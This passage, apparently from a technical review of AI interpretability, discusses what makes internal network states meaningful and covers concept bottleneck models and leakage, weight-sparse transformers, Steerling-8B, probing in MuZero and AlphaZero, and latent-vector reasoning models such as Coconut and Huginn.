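All four vectors lie on a straight line, in the order shown, and the second letter alternates between *b* and *a* along it, so no weighted sum with a single cut-off can identify the second letter. A network could still find it by reading the first letter from the larger number, subtracting that letter, and reading the second from what remains. Geiger and colleagues report that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use codes of this kind, called onion representations. They knew of no confirmed example in a large pretrained language model, so a linear limit may exclude little there.

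The limit is too weak in another respect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. Nothing later in the model reads this neuron. Another direction determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can link the two, so that swapping the gender appears to change the verb.

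Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and the number direction is −1 for both, because both are singular. A positive value there produces "are". The map uses the sum of the two values, and number minus gender, as its coordinates:

| | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 | is |
| "The woman" | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 | is |
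| "The man" with the woman's sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | are |

The swap has turned information about gender into a change of number, although the model never connects the two. The researchers call this a parasite feature. They also found them using linear maps on real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A successful swap is therefore weak evidence by itself, even when the map is simple.

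### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that works only because it memorised answers should fail on inputs it hasn't seen. In Sutter and colleagues' language experiments, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but had low accuracy when the test sentences contained only new names. A map that captured how the models represent the order of giver and receiver should have worked on new names too.

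Geiger and colleagues consider this kind of test central to explanation. If a child solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs, she should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. They cite a study in which finding a model's variables with linear maps helped predict how the model would handle variants of a task. For instance, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers could use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

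This requirement is hard to add to Johnston and Williams's definitions because the map in the theorem covers every possible input by construction, which leaves no new inputs to test it on. The requirement must instead apply to how someone finds the map, by fitting it to some inputs and testing it on others. Membership in the distributed class would then depend on how much the test inputs differ from the inputs used for fitting. The maps discussed above worked on new sentences but failed on new names.

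A strict version would also exclude representations with a narrow range. If a network recognises when two faces have the same expression but not when two arrows have the same direction, it may still represent sameness of expression. A table of distances between three towns gives no distances to a fourth, but its entries are still meaningful.

### Requiring the system to use the information

One remaining objection is that a representation has to do something for the system itself. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a state to represent a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. In the two-variable algorithm, *R* meets all three. Its value depends on whether the second pair matches, the answer depends on that value, and setting *R* to the wrong value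 produces a wrong answer.

We can say that networks misrepresent things only if we sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one. Suppose a network follows the two-variable algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different items as the same. We could say that it made a mistake. But a slightly more complicated algorithm, with an exception for this input, would describe the network perfectly, and then there would be no mistake to explain.

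It is also difficult to show by intervention that a network uses a variable. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes *L* but ignores it, and computes its final answer *A* directly from all four items. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is −1, then *R* always equals *L* × *A*, so one can describe the circuit with *L* and *R* instead of *L* and *A*. Every swap of *L* or *R* then gives the answer that the two-variable algorithm predicts, although the circuit never compares *L* with *R*. The map is a single multiplication, so even a fairly strict limit on complexity might allow it.

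Testing the parts separately would expose some of these cases. Changing only the gender neuron doesn't affect the verb, and the number direction carries no information about gender. In a genuine feature, the same part of the network should both carry the information and affect the output. But this test would wrongly exclude backup copies and stored facts that aren't needed for any of the test questions, so researchers would have to test copies together and ask a wide range of questions.

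The requirement of use has an advantage over the other two because it also rules out the interpretation that gives a network's entire run a single meaning, such as "B is nearer to A than to C". The map from run to meaning is very simple, since it depends only on the output, and it works just as well on new photographs. But no later step takes the whole run as its input, so the system can't be using the run as a representation.

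A requirement of use, combined with a limit on the map's complexity, would probably keep the distributed and unconstrained classes separate. The random language models would then be unconstrained, because their normal answers don't depend systematically on who gave what to whom. However, there is still no precise definition of use in a large network. *Parasite Features* relies on the idea that two directions can be causally independent in a model's normal operation, but treats it informally because it is hard to define when every layer mixes so many signals.

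## Networks trained to have meaningful parts, and what it costs

Anyone who interprets a finished network has to decide which maps from its states to meanings are acceptable. Designers can avoid part of this problem by choosing some of the meanings before training and rewarding the network for using them. They can also restrict the network's connections to make its parts easier to interpret. Either method may make the network perform worse, and several experiments have measured by how much.

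### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour, and then decides from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models by giving one layer of a network exactly one unit per concept. The first part of the network, *g*, turns the input *x* into concept scores *ĉ*, and the second part, *f*, turns the scores into an answer *ŷ*:

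*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

In joint training, both parts learn at the same time by minimising the error of the answer plus λ times the error of the concepts. A large λ keeps the scores close to the human labels, while a small one lets them deviate further. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concepts instead of *g*'s predictions. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its predictions.

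Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to tell 200 species of bird apart in photographs, using 112 attributes.

| Model | X-rays: root mean square error, in grades | Birds: share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
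| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network that also predicts concepts but may ignore them | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The joint bottleneck beat the standard network on x-rays, but it also learned from concept labels, which the standard network did not have. The network in the last row had the same labels, so it is a fairer comparison. The joint bottleneck did no worse than that network on x-rays but was 3.7 percentage points less accurate on birds.

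In return, a person can correct the model. Suppose it predicts severe arthritis partly because it scored a speck on the x-ray as a bone spur. A radiologist can set the score for "bone spur" to zero, and *f* recomputes the grade. An ordinary network has no such score to correct. In a simulation that used the dataset's own labels as the corrections, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on x-rays from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. This doesn't show how well real doctors would work with the model.

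The bottleneck also helped when the backgrounds of the photographs were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scene for training and shuffled the scenes for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck was less likely to associate them with any one scene.

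### When a score carries more than its name

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose the only relevant concept is "black wings", and a network gives crows a score of 0.9 and ravens a score of 0.8. Both scores mean "yes", but *f* can learn to answer "raven" whenever the score is below 0.85. This is called leakage. The model appears to decide from wing colour, which can't distinguish the two birds.

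Leakage also spoils corrections. If an ornithologist confirms that a raven's wings are black and sets the score to 1, the model now predicts "crow". Koh and colleagues similarly found that, in a joint model with a small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error on x-rays.

Accuracy figures don't reveal leakage, since it often improves them. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that the scores *ĉ* give about the answer *y* beyond what the true yes-or-no concepts *c* give:

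*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If crows and ravens are equally common, knowing that the wings are black leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes and extends another test, which keeps only concepts that should be irrelevant to the task and checks whether the model can still answer.

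Low leakage doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, measured as how much more information a predicted concept gives about the answer than its true value does. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a design called ECBM scored only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so training does little to push extra information about the answer into them.

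The simplest remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds every score to yes or no. *f* then receives the same input for crows and ravens, and the model gets half of them wrong unless someone adds a concept that separates them. Some of the accuracy of softer bottlenecks may therefore come from not fully enforcing the bottleneck. Joint training gives a network the most freedom to alter its concepts, and it also came closest to the standard network's accuracy on birds.

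Even without leakage, only one layer has assigned meanings, and the network *g* that produces the scores is as hard to interpret as before. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced concept predictions back to the input and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. The bird data may encourage this. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, so a network can score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak.

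### Forcing most weights to zero

Designers can also limit a network's connections without choosing its concepts in advance. A unit that takes input from only a few others is easier to understand than one that takes input from thousands, and the network is less able to spread a concept over many units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code this way. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

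For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, a pruning program searched for the part of a model that performs the task. It deleted as many nodes as it could while keeping the error on the task below a fixed limit. A node is a single neuron or a single channel that carries a number between components, and deleting it means freezing it at its average value. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them (the edges) form the circuit for that task.

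One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. The first layer computes two numbers at each position in the text. The quote detector is positive at any opening quotation mark. The quote type is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the text looks for positions where the detector is positive. It finds the opening mark and copies the quote type from there. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

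Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the circuit's task, while removing only the circuit severely reduced it. The two numbers in the quotation circuit therefore meet the requirement of use, since the later layer works by reading them.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but 0.05 over 40, the same as one bracket over 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long nested lists would cause the model to make errors, and they did. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which is good evidence that the circuit describes something real and not just an oddity of sparse training.

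These examples are among the easiest. The team chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In the circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked beyond selected tasks to single weights, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

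### Small circuits at a high price

To compare sparse and ordinary (dense) models fairly, Gao and colleagues chose a pair that predicted Python code about equally well. The circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller on average. The relation between ability, circuit size and model size was as follows:

- Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse.
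- Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. The same number of connections is then spread over more units, so each unit has fewer.
- Nobody has yet kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A sparse model, in which most weights are zero, needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. This is partly because graphics chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so a weight of zero takes as much work as any other. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not close the gap, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones.

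Sparse models may help researchers study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. They changed the sparse model's representation of quote type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

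### A language model with a concept layer

Early concept bottlenecks needed a person to label the concepts in every training example. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models that link images with text have since made this labeling unnecessary for images. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adapts concept bottlenecks to text, using a layer in which each neuron learns a chosen concept, and applies them to classification datasets of more than 500,000 samples.

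The company Guide Labs has gone much further. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) announced that they had built a large concept-based model "without sacrificing performance", which the company released as Steerling-8B in February 2026. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts.

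Just before Steerling-8B chooses a word, a concept module splits its activation vector **h** into three parts:

**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**

The vector **k** is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, and **u** is a similar sum for about three times as many "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual **ε** is whatever remains. Because the model's last step is linear, the score of every possible word is exactly the sum of contributions from these parts. For example, one can list how much the concept "Risk and Danger" added to the score of each word in an answer about investing.

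Guide Labs defines the residual as **h** − **k** − **u**, so **k**, **u** and the residual always add up to the original vector, **h**. Suppose **h** contributes 10 points to a word's score, of which 3 come from labelled concepts, 5 from unknown ones and 2 from the residual. If the module wrongly gave the labelled concepts only 1 point, the residual would grow to 4, the total would still be 10, and the model would write the same word. In normal use, the module therefore describes the vector without restricting it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats bypasses around a bottleneck as a direct route for leakage. Guide Labs counteracts this by randomly suppressing parts of the residual during training, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

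The company reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to the model's output, a figure that includes the unknown concepts. In the example above, the figure would be 80%, although labelled concepts supply only 30%.

A comment on a forum post about *Steerling-8B* raised a related doubt, that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. Guide Labs tested whether adding a concept's direction inside the model changes the text it generates. At first this worked unevenly, and roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly their directions were added. Further training with these interventions improved the results, but it taught the model to respond to interventions, which doesn't show whether its ordinary answers depend on the labelled concepts.

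Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. All of this evidence comes from the developer. The models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance.

### Does required meaning always cost performance?

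The x-ray results show that it doesn't have to. Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which a bottleneck helps. The input has *d* numbers, the answer depends on them only through *k* concepts, and all relationships are linear with some random noise. With plenty of training data, the error above the unavoidable minimum satisfies

excess error with bottleneck / excess error without ≤ ((*k*/*d*)σ*ʸ*² + σ*ᶜ*²) / (σ*ʸ*² + σ*ᶜ*²)

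where σ*ʸ*² is the noise in the answers and σ*ᶜ*² the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, answer noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1 = 0.1. If the concept noise is 10, the limit rises to about 0.91 and the guaranteed advantage nearly disappears. Concepts are therefore most useful when they are few, easy to recognise and sufficient for the answer. Doctors grade arthritis by the same concepts that the x-ray model used, so that task comes close to this ideal.

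It is less clear whether the penalty shrinks as models grow. Guide Labs trained pairs of smaller models with and without the concept module and found a small, fixed offset between their curves of performance against computing power. But the computing budgets it plots for models with the module differ only by a factor of about 30. The smallest models also distort the trend, because the module made up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. Comparing Steerling-8B with a model of the same size and training but no module would give much better evidence. For weight-sparse models, larger size improves the tradeoff, but there is no sign yet that it removes the need for an enormous amount of extra computing power.

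A fixed vocabulary limits a model only if the model has to stay within it. The number of concepts is rarely the problem, since 112 yes-or-no attributes allow 2¹¹² combinations, far more than 200 species need. But if two species have the same values for all 112, a hard bottleneck cannot separate them, however it is trained. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise argues that the chosen concepts fundamentally limit the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability.

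Designers usually respond by letting the model use information that its chosen concepts don't capture, through soft scores, unknown concepts or a residual. When Guide Labs removed the residual from a smaller model, the model lost so much ability that the company put the residual back, even though unknown concepts were still available. This result gives some support to Johnston and Williams's conjecture that concepts can hinder learning, at least when people choose the concepts in advance. Weight-sparse training doesn't impose a list of concepts, but researchers have to work out what each part means after training.

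## MuZero and language models that reason in vectors

Some designers train a network only to make good predictions and put no constraints on its internal states. DeepMind did this with MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess, the Japanese board game shogi and 57 Atari video games. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) point out that nothing requires MuZero's hidden states to match the real state of the game or to mean anything else. The design therefore guarantees only that these states belong to the unconstrained class, which puts no condition on meaning. Experiments are needed to find out whether they acquire meanings anyway.

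### Planning inside hidden states

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, had the rules of each game, so it could look ahead by trying out moves on a virtual board. MuZero has to learn what its actions lead to. It uses three functions, which it trains together:

1. The representation function *h* turns what MuZero has observed, such as a board or a screen, into a hidden state *s*⁰.
2. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
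3. The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and returns a policy, which is a probability for each action, and a value, which is the reward to expect from then on.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies *h* once and *g* three times, without ever producing a picture of the resulting board. It can't explore every sequence of moves, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends the most promising sequences. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the rule for choosing which action to explore next from a hidden state. It is the action *a* with the highest score

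*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *p*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the action's average value in the search so far, *p*(*a*) is its probability under the policy, *N*(*a*) is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries, and *c* is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried move A eight times, with an average value of 0.5, and move B once, with a value of 0.6. The policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. A scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3/9 ≈ 0.83, and B scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/2 ≈ 0.98, so the search tries B next. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero chooses its real action according to how often the search tried each one.

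For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played, encodes the first position and applies *g* five times with the actions it really took. It then adjusts all three functions to reduce the sum of three errors at every step:

- The reward error compares the predicted reward with the one MuZero received.
- The value error compares the predicted value with the final result of a board game. For Atari, the comparison is with the rewards of the next several steps plus an estimate of the rest.
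- The policy error compares the predicted policy with how the search divided its tries among the actions.

The search usually improves on the policy's first guess, so the network learns from the search results, and the improved network makes the next search better. None of the errors measures how closely a hidden state matches the board or the screen.

In a made-up game, for example, a van starts with three units of fuel. Driving uses one unit and earns a point, while waiting earns nothing. The screen also shows the van's colour. MuZero's hidden states can leave out the colour, because it never affects the reward, but they can't leave out the fuel. If a full van and an empty one had the same hidden state, *g* would predict the same reward for driving in both cases, and one prediction would be wrong. So a model that predicts rewards perfectly must have different hidden states wherever the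 same actions would earn different rewards. But those states can take any form. They might encode the four fuel levels as 0, 1, 2 and 3, or as four long lists of numbers with no visible pattern. Training on predictions therefore pushes MuZero to keep the information that affects reward, but doesn't ensure that anyone can read it.

### How good the learned model was

In 2019 MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score on the Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the 57 games. In Go, MuZero's learned model could replace the real rules even in searches of ten seconds per move, though it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. More search helped much less in Atari, where the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues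 suggest that the learned model may be less accurate there.

Jinke He and colleagues tested this accuracy directly. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three simpler games: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and breaking bricks with a ball (Breakout). They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the real game would give. The predictions for the agent's own way of playing were nearly perfect over short sequences but worse over longer ones. From the same familiar positions, the model made larger errors on sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

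This limits what MuZero can discover by planning. In experiments by He and colleagues, MuZero searched with equal probabilities for all actions instead of its learned policy, and estimated the value of the final positions by playing random actions inside the model. Planning this way failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it was much worse than planning with the real rules. When the learned policy guided the search, planning slightly improved play in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The policy seems to also keep the search away from actions for which the model is unreliable.

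It is therefore reasonable to read a hidden state as "the situation after these actions", at least for actions that MuZero often takes. This reading is less accurate for rarer actions, and it may cover only the aspects of a situation that affect reward, since He and colleagues measured only those. They also didn't test board games, where the earlier results with long searches suggest that MuZero's model is more accurate.

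### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network receives the board as input and predicts a policy and a value, again with no requirement on what happens in between. It learned entirely from games against itself, so it couldn't have picked up concepts from human players. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which former world champion Vladimir Kramnik co-wrote, tested whether the network had nonetheless developed concepts that chess players use.

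The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores positions using separate measures for features such as king safety and threats, and wrote 116 more. For each concept, they trained linear probes on the activations of each of the network's 20 layers, using positions from human games. They penalised each probe for using many activations, to limit how much it could compute itself, and trained probes on the raw board for comparison.

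Many concepts were easier to read from the network than from the raw board, so the network must have partly computed them. An *r*² of 1 means that a probe predicts a concept perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, *r*² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards in well-trained networks. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and their accuracy rose from layer to layer. This suggests that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead, before any search.

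Probes for several pawn concepts had low accuracy in every layer, possibly because the penalty makes it hard to track many pawns at once. The difference in material between the two sides was easiest to read in an early layer and much harder in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either discard this information after using it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

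In 12 positions, the probe for Stockfish's evaluation rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges of pieces, so its evaluation needn't allow for such a capture, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange. The probe had apparently found AlphaZero's own evaluation, which differs from Stockfish's human-written one because the two programs search differently.

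McGrath and colleagues note that their probes show correlation and can't prove that AlphaZero uses the concepts. The results also don't carry over directly to MuZero, because AlphaZero's network always starts from a real board, while MuZero has to keep track of threats through several imagined moves.

Such a network might also represent concepts that humans don't have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search of AlphaZero for concepts that human games lack. Researchers first checked that another AI system could learn each concept, then turned the concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. Puzzles can teach a concept that has no name. So a probe's failure to find a familiar concept is poor evidence that a state means nothing.

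Parts of a representation can therefore have meanings even when nothing requires them to. But as with large language models, researchers have interpreted only some of AlphaZero, so the unconstrained class is still the only one we can be sure it belongs to.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

Language models usually work through hard problems in writing, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. To write each token, the model computes an activation vector in its last layer, converts it into a score for every token, and picks one, which becomes its next input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that choosing a token discards everything else the vector represented, such as doubt between two possible next steps. Attention at later positions can still reach activations from layers before the last, but a result that appears only in the last layer can get back to the first layer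 only through the chosen token.

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, removes this restriction. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model uses its last activation vector as its next input, as if the vector were a word. A vector used this way is called a latent vector. After a fixed number of latent vectors, often six, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer.

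The model learns this in stages. Suppose a written solution to a problem about puzzles has the steps 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

1. The model first trains on all three written steps and the answer.
2. Latent vectors then replace the first step, and the model learns to continue with "5 × 8 = 40".
3. In later stages, they replace the second and third steps, until only the answer remains as text.

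Training scores only the remaining text, so a latent vector has to help predict that text but doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaces. As with MuZero's hidden states, nothing specifies what the vector should mean.

### Several branches in one vector

Hao and colleagues argued that a latent vector can keep several lines of reasoning open at once. In an example with invented categories, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and every zug is a florp. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple.

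A model that reasons in writing has to choose between "Rex is a wug" and "Rex is a zug". If it chooses the zug, it arrives at the florp and has to go back. A vector can include both. Suppose each category has its own direction, written **w**, **z**, **b**, **f** and **g**, and all these directions are perpendicular. After one step from dax, the latent vector could be

**v**₁ = ½**w** + ½**z**

The next step replaces each category with the one it leads to:

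**v**₂ = ½**b** + ½**f**

Reading **v**₂ along the direction for blicket gives ½, and along the direction for gorple gives 0, so the answer is blicket. The model has followed both branches in two steps. This is breadth-first search, which covers everything one step away before anything two steps away.

The method has limits. Three choices at each of six steps could produce 3⁶ = 729 branches, each with a tiny share of the vector. The branches interfere once there are more categories than perpendicular directions. The vector **v**₂ also doesn't record which route led to blicket.

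The meaning of **v**₁ is not obvious either. Rex is both a wug and a zug, so **v**₁ represents two true conclusions. But a model that was unsure which of two words to write next could have the same vector, which would then represent two competing guesses. Only the way later steps use the vector can show which reading is right.

Hao and colleagues' evidence for such a search comes from stopping Coconut partway through a problem and making it continue in words. After one latent vector, the model gave four categories as possible next steps, with "lempus" the most likely at 33%. After two, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", one of the other three, so it had not settled on "lempus" after the first vector. However, we would also expect spread-out probabilities from a model that hasn't yet worked anything out.

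### Running the same layers again

A recurrent-depth model also does extra work in vectors, but does it before choosing each token. In Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, the model, called Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and three groups of layers:

1. Two layers encode the text as vectors **e**.
2. Four core layers take **e** and a state **s**, which is random at first, and compute a new state. They then do the same again with the new state, as many times as the user wants.
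3. Two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

In symbols, **s**ᵢ = *R*(**e**, **s**ᵢ₋₁), where *R* stands for the core layers. With 32 repetitions, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

An old method for finding square roots works on the same principle. To find √10, start with any positive guess *s* and repeatedly replace it with (*s* + 10/*s*)/2. Starting from 1, this gives 5.5, 3.66, 3.20 and 3.162, correct to three decimal places. The rule never changes, extra repetitions improve the answer, and other starting guesses lead to the same result. The rule has to use the number 10 at every step, because otherwise the answer would depend only on the starting guess. Geiping and colleagues feed **e** into every repetition for a similar reason. During training they vary the number of repetitions at random so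 that the model works with many different numbers.

Every intermediate guess in the square-root method is an estimate of √10. Huginn's states may not be as easy to interpret, since training again rewards only the predicted text. But Geiping and colleagues found that some states move in orbits when the model handles numbers, much like the circles and helices in ordinary language models.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Huginn's accuracy rose from 23% with four repetitions to 38% with 32. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from zero with one repetition to about 35% with 32, or 42% with more lenient marking. In the mathematics test, the model also wrote out its steps, so the repetitions added to written reasoning rather than replacing it.

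The group also trained a version that passes through the core only once. After the same amount of text, it solved about 2% of the mathematics problems, compared with 9% for Huginn. This shows that repetition helps a model with a given number of parameters, but not that it is the best use of computing power, because Huginn's 132 layers of computation require far more of it than the other version's eight.

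### Accuracy and cost

Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with written reasoning on GSM8k and on two sets of logic puzzles with invented categories, ProntoQA and ProsQA. ProsQA has more misleading branches than ProntoQA. All the models started from GPT-2, and the table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
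| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's staged training, with identical pause markers instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's staged training, with nothing in place of the vectors | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

On ProsQA, Coconut scored much higher than written reasoning and used only about 14 tokens and vectors per question instead of 49 tokens. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the staged training, which gradually removes the written steps, and very little came from the latent vectors, since the last two rows are nearly as good. Without the stages, Coconut scored only 76.1%.

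In mathematics, the vectors did help, by 10 points over the pause markers. Coconut was still almost 9 points less accurate than written reasoning, though it used only a third as many tokens. The difference can be larger in a better model. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) repeated the comparison with a Llama model of one billion parameters, and written reasoning scored 59.4% on GSM8k while Coconut scored 35.7%. Coconut's published score for that model was 45.3%. CODI, which trains latent vectors to imitate the internal states of a model that reasons in writing, scored 56.0%.

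The two approaches also differ in how much context, time and memory they use. As *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) explains, a longer written chain or series of latent vectors takes up more of a model's context, the text it can process at once, whereas repeating layers takes up none. But each repetition is another pass through the core layers, so 32 repetitions take about 32 times as long in those layers as one. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that standard software stores separate attention data for every repetition, which can take more memory than small devices have.

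Huginn can use less computation and memory. It can stop repeating when two successive predictions are almost the same, which lowered its score on a conversation test only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56. It can also reuse the memory from earlier repetitions without scoring lower on that test.

### Whether latent vectors matter

If a model gives the same answer without its latent vectors, the answer probably didn't come from a search inside them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether models need these vectors by ending the latent stage early. Coconut and CODI models rarely needed any of them to reach their final answers on the two logic tasks, but needed at least some on GSM8k.

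Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same for ProsQA in four other models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing all the latent vectors lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. They also converted each latent vector into scores for words and tracked these scores from step to step. The final answer had the highest score from the first step onwards, whereas breadth-first search should have favoured nearby categories first. The models had apparently found the answer while reading the question and kept it through the latent steps. This is a particular problem for Coconut, because Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require search.

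Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got a different result with small models that they trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task. A two-layer model had an accuracy of 94.5% with latent vectors and 13.8% without them, and its vectors showed signs of representing several possible next steps. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model had never had to answer without latent vectors. Still, these models are the best evidence that a vector can hold several branches. Making their vectors longer also helped much more than adding layers, as one would expect if each branch needs room in the vector.

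Ordinary language models don't seem to acquire this ability just from being given mixed inputs. In a method called Soft Thinking, the next input is an average of word vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities for those words. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that in the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, the mixtures usually contained little besides the most likely word. Their average uncertainty was about that of a choice between two words with probabilities of 96% and 4%. Replacing one mixture with its most likely word made almost no difference to the activations that followed. Where the mixtures were more even, the model was often choosing between prepositions or punctuation marks rather than between lines of reasoning.

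On math problems, some latent vectors do affect the answer. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one of six latent vectors with zeros and let the model continue. In several models, this changed 10 to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8k, but mostly less than 10% on common-sense questions. The middle vectors often mattered most, and the effects were smaller in stronger models. A vector of zeros is an unnatural input, so some answers may have changed because it disrupted the model rather than because information was lost.

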